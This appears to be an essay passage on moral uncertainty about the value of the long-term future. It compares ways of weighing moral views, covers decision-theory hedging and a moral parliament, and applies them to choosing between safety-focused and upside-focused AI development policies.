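In the first row, the safety-focused option comes out ahead only because of the risk of dystopia. If the upside-focused option had an extra 10% chance of extinction instead of its 10% chance of dystopia, it would be worth 0.70 on all three views, against an average of 0.53 for the safety-focused option. Someone could therefore accept the first scale and still take a 30% risk of extinction for a 70% chance of the best feasible future.

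The choice of scale matters just as much in the running example, which has no dystopia. Suppose the ordinary future is a common-sense utopia. If all three views agree about the gap in value between extinction and the best future, the survival project gains about ten times as much as the quality project, but on the pairwise scale, the quality project gains over 400 times as much as the survival project. The two projects tie if the best future is about 14 times as valuable on the view with no limit as on the other two.

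### Which scale is right?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If value has no limit, the best feasible future was therefore over a billion times better than it had seemed, while saving one life was as good as before. Someone who kept the best future fixed at 1 would have had to cut the value that the view with no limit gives to saving a life to less than a billionth of what it had been. They would have almost stopped taking that view into account because there was more room for good things. The same objection applies to any scale that fixes the value of the worst feasible future.

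Equalising variance avoids favouring views on which everything matters enormously. But it requires a fixed set of probabilities for how the future might go, and the result can depend on them. If the probabilities are 5% for the best feasible future, 74% for common-sense utopia, 20% for extinction and 1% for the worst feasible future, the upside-focused option wins. If the worst future's probability is instead 0.1%, and common-sense utopia's is 74.9%, the safety-focused option wins. This happens because a less likely worst future adds less variance on the view with only an upper limit, so that view's values have to be scaled up more. It seems perverse to give more weight to concern about an outcome because that outcome is less likely.

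In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that someone who follows the theory they think most likely can end up making a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory they find at all credible. He says that equalising variance has the same problem.

One attraction of the pairwise scale is that a future of a size people can imagine has a similar value on all three views. After the rescaling, common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the view with no limit and 0.8 on the other two. But the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limit and 1 on the others. Someone who has more than about 8% confidence in the view with no limit, and who divides the rest equally between the other two, should therefore choose the upside-focused option. If value grew in strict proportion to the number of stars, far less confidence would be enough.

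This is the fanaticism problem again, with an unlikely moral view in place of an unlikely event. Forethought raises it for equalising variance and for scales that fix the value of something familiar, such as stubbing a toe. Suppose someone gives a little credence to the view that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than most others. They should probably also give some credence to the view that the best uses are 100,000 times better, or ten billion times better. If their confidence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, the expected value of the best use has no finite limit, as in the St. Petersburg game.

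One could object that people who put no limit on value should want influence mainly in universes where they could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this as a reason to give the view that value has no limit little influence in our universe. The objection relies on the strange idea that a view has a fixed amount of influence to share among possible universes.

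Assigning extinction and the best future the same values on each view doesn't avoid fanaticism either. On that scale, about 0.02% confidence in the view with only an upper limit is enough to make the safety-focused option better. The argument against this scale is still convincing, but the case for any particular replacement is much weaker. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that the gap between extinction and the best future should probably count for more on the view with no limit. This favours improving the future's quality when no option risks anything worse than extinction.

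### Uncertainty about how to treat risk

Someone can know what every outcome is worth and still be unsure which decision rule to use. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) discusses uncertainty between two such rules. Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act likely to cause the best results, while under evidential decision theory they should choose the act that gives them the best evidence that things will go well.

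MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which you can take a closed box alone or take a stick of gum as well. A reliable predictor has put a million doses of a cure in the box only if she foresaw that you would leave the gum. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so causal decision theory recommends taking the gum too. But only the gum is at stake if causal decision theory is right, while a million lives are at stake if evidential decision theory is right. They therefore think you should hedge by leaving the gum, even if you find causal decision theory more plausible.

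They also imagine a $5 book from the future that proves which theory is correct. If people should just follow the correct theory, they should never buy the book, because whichever theory is correct, following it straight away saves $5. With lives at stake, refusing to buy the book seems reckless. So there must be a sense in which people should take their own uncertainty into account.

The same reasoning applies to someone who is unsure whether to maximise expected value or use risk-weighted expected utility with p². A natural way to put the two rules on a common scale is to assume that they agree about the value of outcomes that are certain. The survival and quality projects have equal expected value, so choosing survival loses no expected value if risk neutrality is right, and any confidence in the risk-averse rule is enough to favour survival.

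If the quality project raised the chance of a great future by 1.5 percentage points instead of one, it would be better than the survival project by 0.0045 in expected value but worse by about 0.0137 under p². The person should then choose the survival project if they are more than about 25% confident in the risk-averse rule. If the two rules were instead scaled to assign the same value to an even chance of the best feasible future and extinction, the threshold would be about 14%. Either way, the rule with higher stakes has more influence but does not dominate, because p² never more than doubles the weight of a small change in probability.

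Stakes can differ far more than this between moral views. MacAskill and colleagues recommend following the higher-stakes theory only if one's confidence in it isn't very much lower than one's confidence in the alternative. Without that restriction, even extremely implausible theories could determine what one should do. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which accidentally killing an insect is as bad as killing a person.

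Uncertainty about risk aversion may not be separate from uncertainty about evidential and causal decision theory. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that on plausible assumptions about the world, evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral choices. This could happen if the universe contains a great many people who think alike. One person's choice is then evidence about what all the others choose, so it resembles a choice made for many planets at once. When a planner chose for 10,000 independent Earths, the survival project's advantage under p² shrank from a factor of 15 to about 1%. So someone who hedges towards evidential decision theory because its stakes are higher may also have to give up much of their risk aversion.

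People can also be risk-averse about which moral view is right. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes a rule called maximin, which scores each option by its value on the view that rates it lowest. The safety-focused option is better than extinction on all three views, and the upside-focused one is far worse than extinction on one of them, so maximin favours safety on any scale that puts extinction at zero. But the rule ignores how plausible the views are, so the view that felling a tree is as bad as killing many people could decide what someone does, however little credence they give it.

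### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom suggested another approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Because a view's number of delegates doesn't depend on its stakes, the person doesn't have to put different views on one scale.

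Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates should believe a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the person never acts on an option that hardly any delegates support.

Suppose each of the three views has thirty delegates. Without a deal, sixty would vote for the safety-focused option and thirty for the upside-focused one. A compromise, invented for this example, would have a 45% chance of the best feasible future, a 35% chance of common-sense utopia, a 20% chance of extinction and no chance of dystopia.

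| | No limit | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with a one-in-three chance of the upside-focused option | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

All ninety delegates prefer the compromise to the lottery. Averaging on the pairwise scale would still favour the upside-focused option, which scores 1,667 against about 1,500 for the compromise. The parliament can therefore reach a different result from averaging, and it gives people a reason to look for AI policies that keep much of the possible gain without the risk of dystopia.

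The bargaining could also go badly if delegates are allowed to extort concessions from one another, a question Rethink Priorities raises. Delegates who put no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be could threaten to support policies with a higher risk of dystopia, and delegates who limit only how good an outcome can be would concede almost anything to stop them.

Majority votes can also produce cycles. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament that decides one issue at a time may make a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than another available series. Putting all of a person's decisions to a single vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry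 and Ord see this defect as almost unavoidable if the parliament is to avoid fanaticism.

A donor can divide their money instead. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend each charity. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A donor with the three views above might give a third of their money to the quality project and two-thirds to the survival project. A government can't divide the decision to launch a superintelligent AI like this.

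### Keeping options open

If finding out which view is right is worth some sacrifice, so is keeping the ability to act on the answer. MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks such a society would probably have very low existential risk, accommodate many moral outlooks, keep many futures open and make collective decisions carefully.

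Forethought suggests ways to delay decisions that would be hard to reverse. Governments could agree to limit AI development to allow more time for deliberation. They could write expiry dates into treaties on digital rights and space, so that later generations would have to renew them. They could also temporarily ban claims on resources beyond Earth.

People with very different views can support such measures. A hasty division of space could waste nearly all the potential value, which matters greatly to those who think value has no limit. Those who think badness has no limit have most reason to prevent a permanent and cruel dictatorship, and risk-averse people have similar reasons to fear one.

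People who hold different views would disagree about how much extinction risk to accept for a better chance of the best feasible future. Suppose a pause in AI development moves one percentage point of probability from common-sense utopia to the best feasible future, but some other disaster might cause extinction in the meantime. Someone who rates common-sense utopia at 0.8, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, would find the pause worthwhile only if it moves less than a quarter of a percentage point from that utopia to extinction. Someone who rates it at 0.0001 would find the pause worthwhile even if all of common-sense utopia's remaining probability went to extinction. Someone who counts only people alive today would also weigh the deaths from disease and old age during the pause against it.

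An international ban that became permanent, as Bostrom fears one might, would also close off the options it was supposed to protect.

The deepest disagreement is about whether it is good for humanity to survive, because keeping its options open means that the worst futures could still happen. Someone who puts a low limit on how good the future can be, but no limit on how bad, may think survival is bad in expectation. They could still help to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but would have reason to oppose a programme to deflect asteroids.
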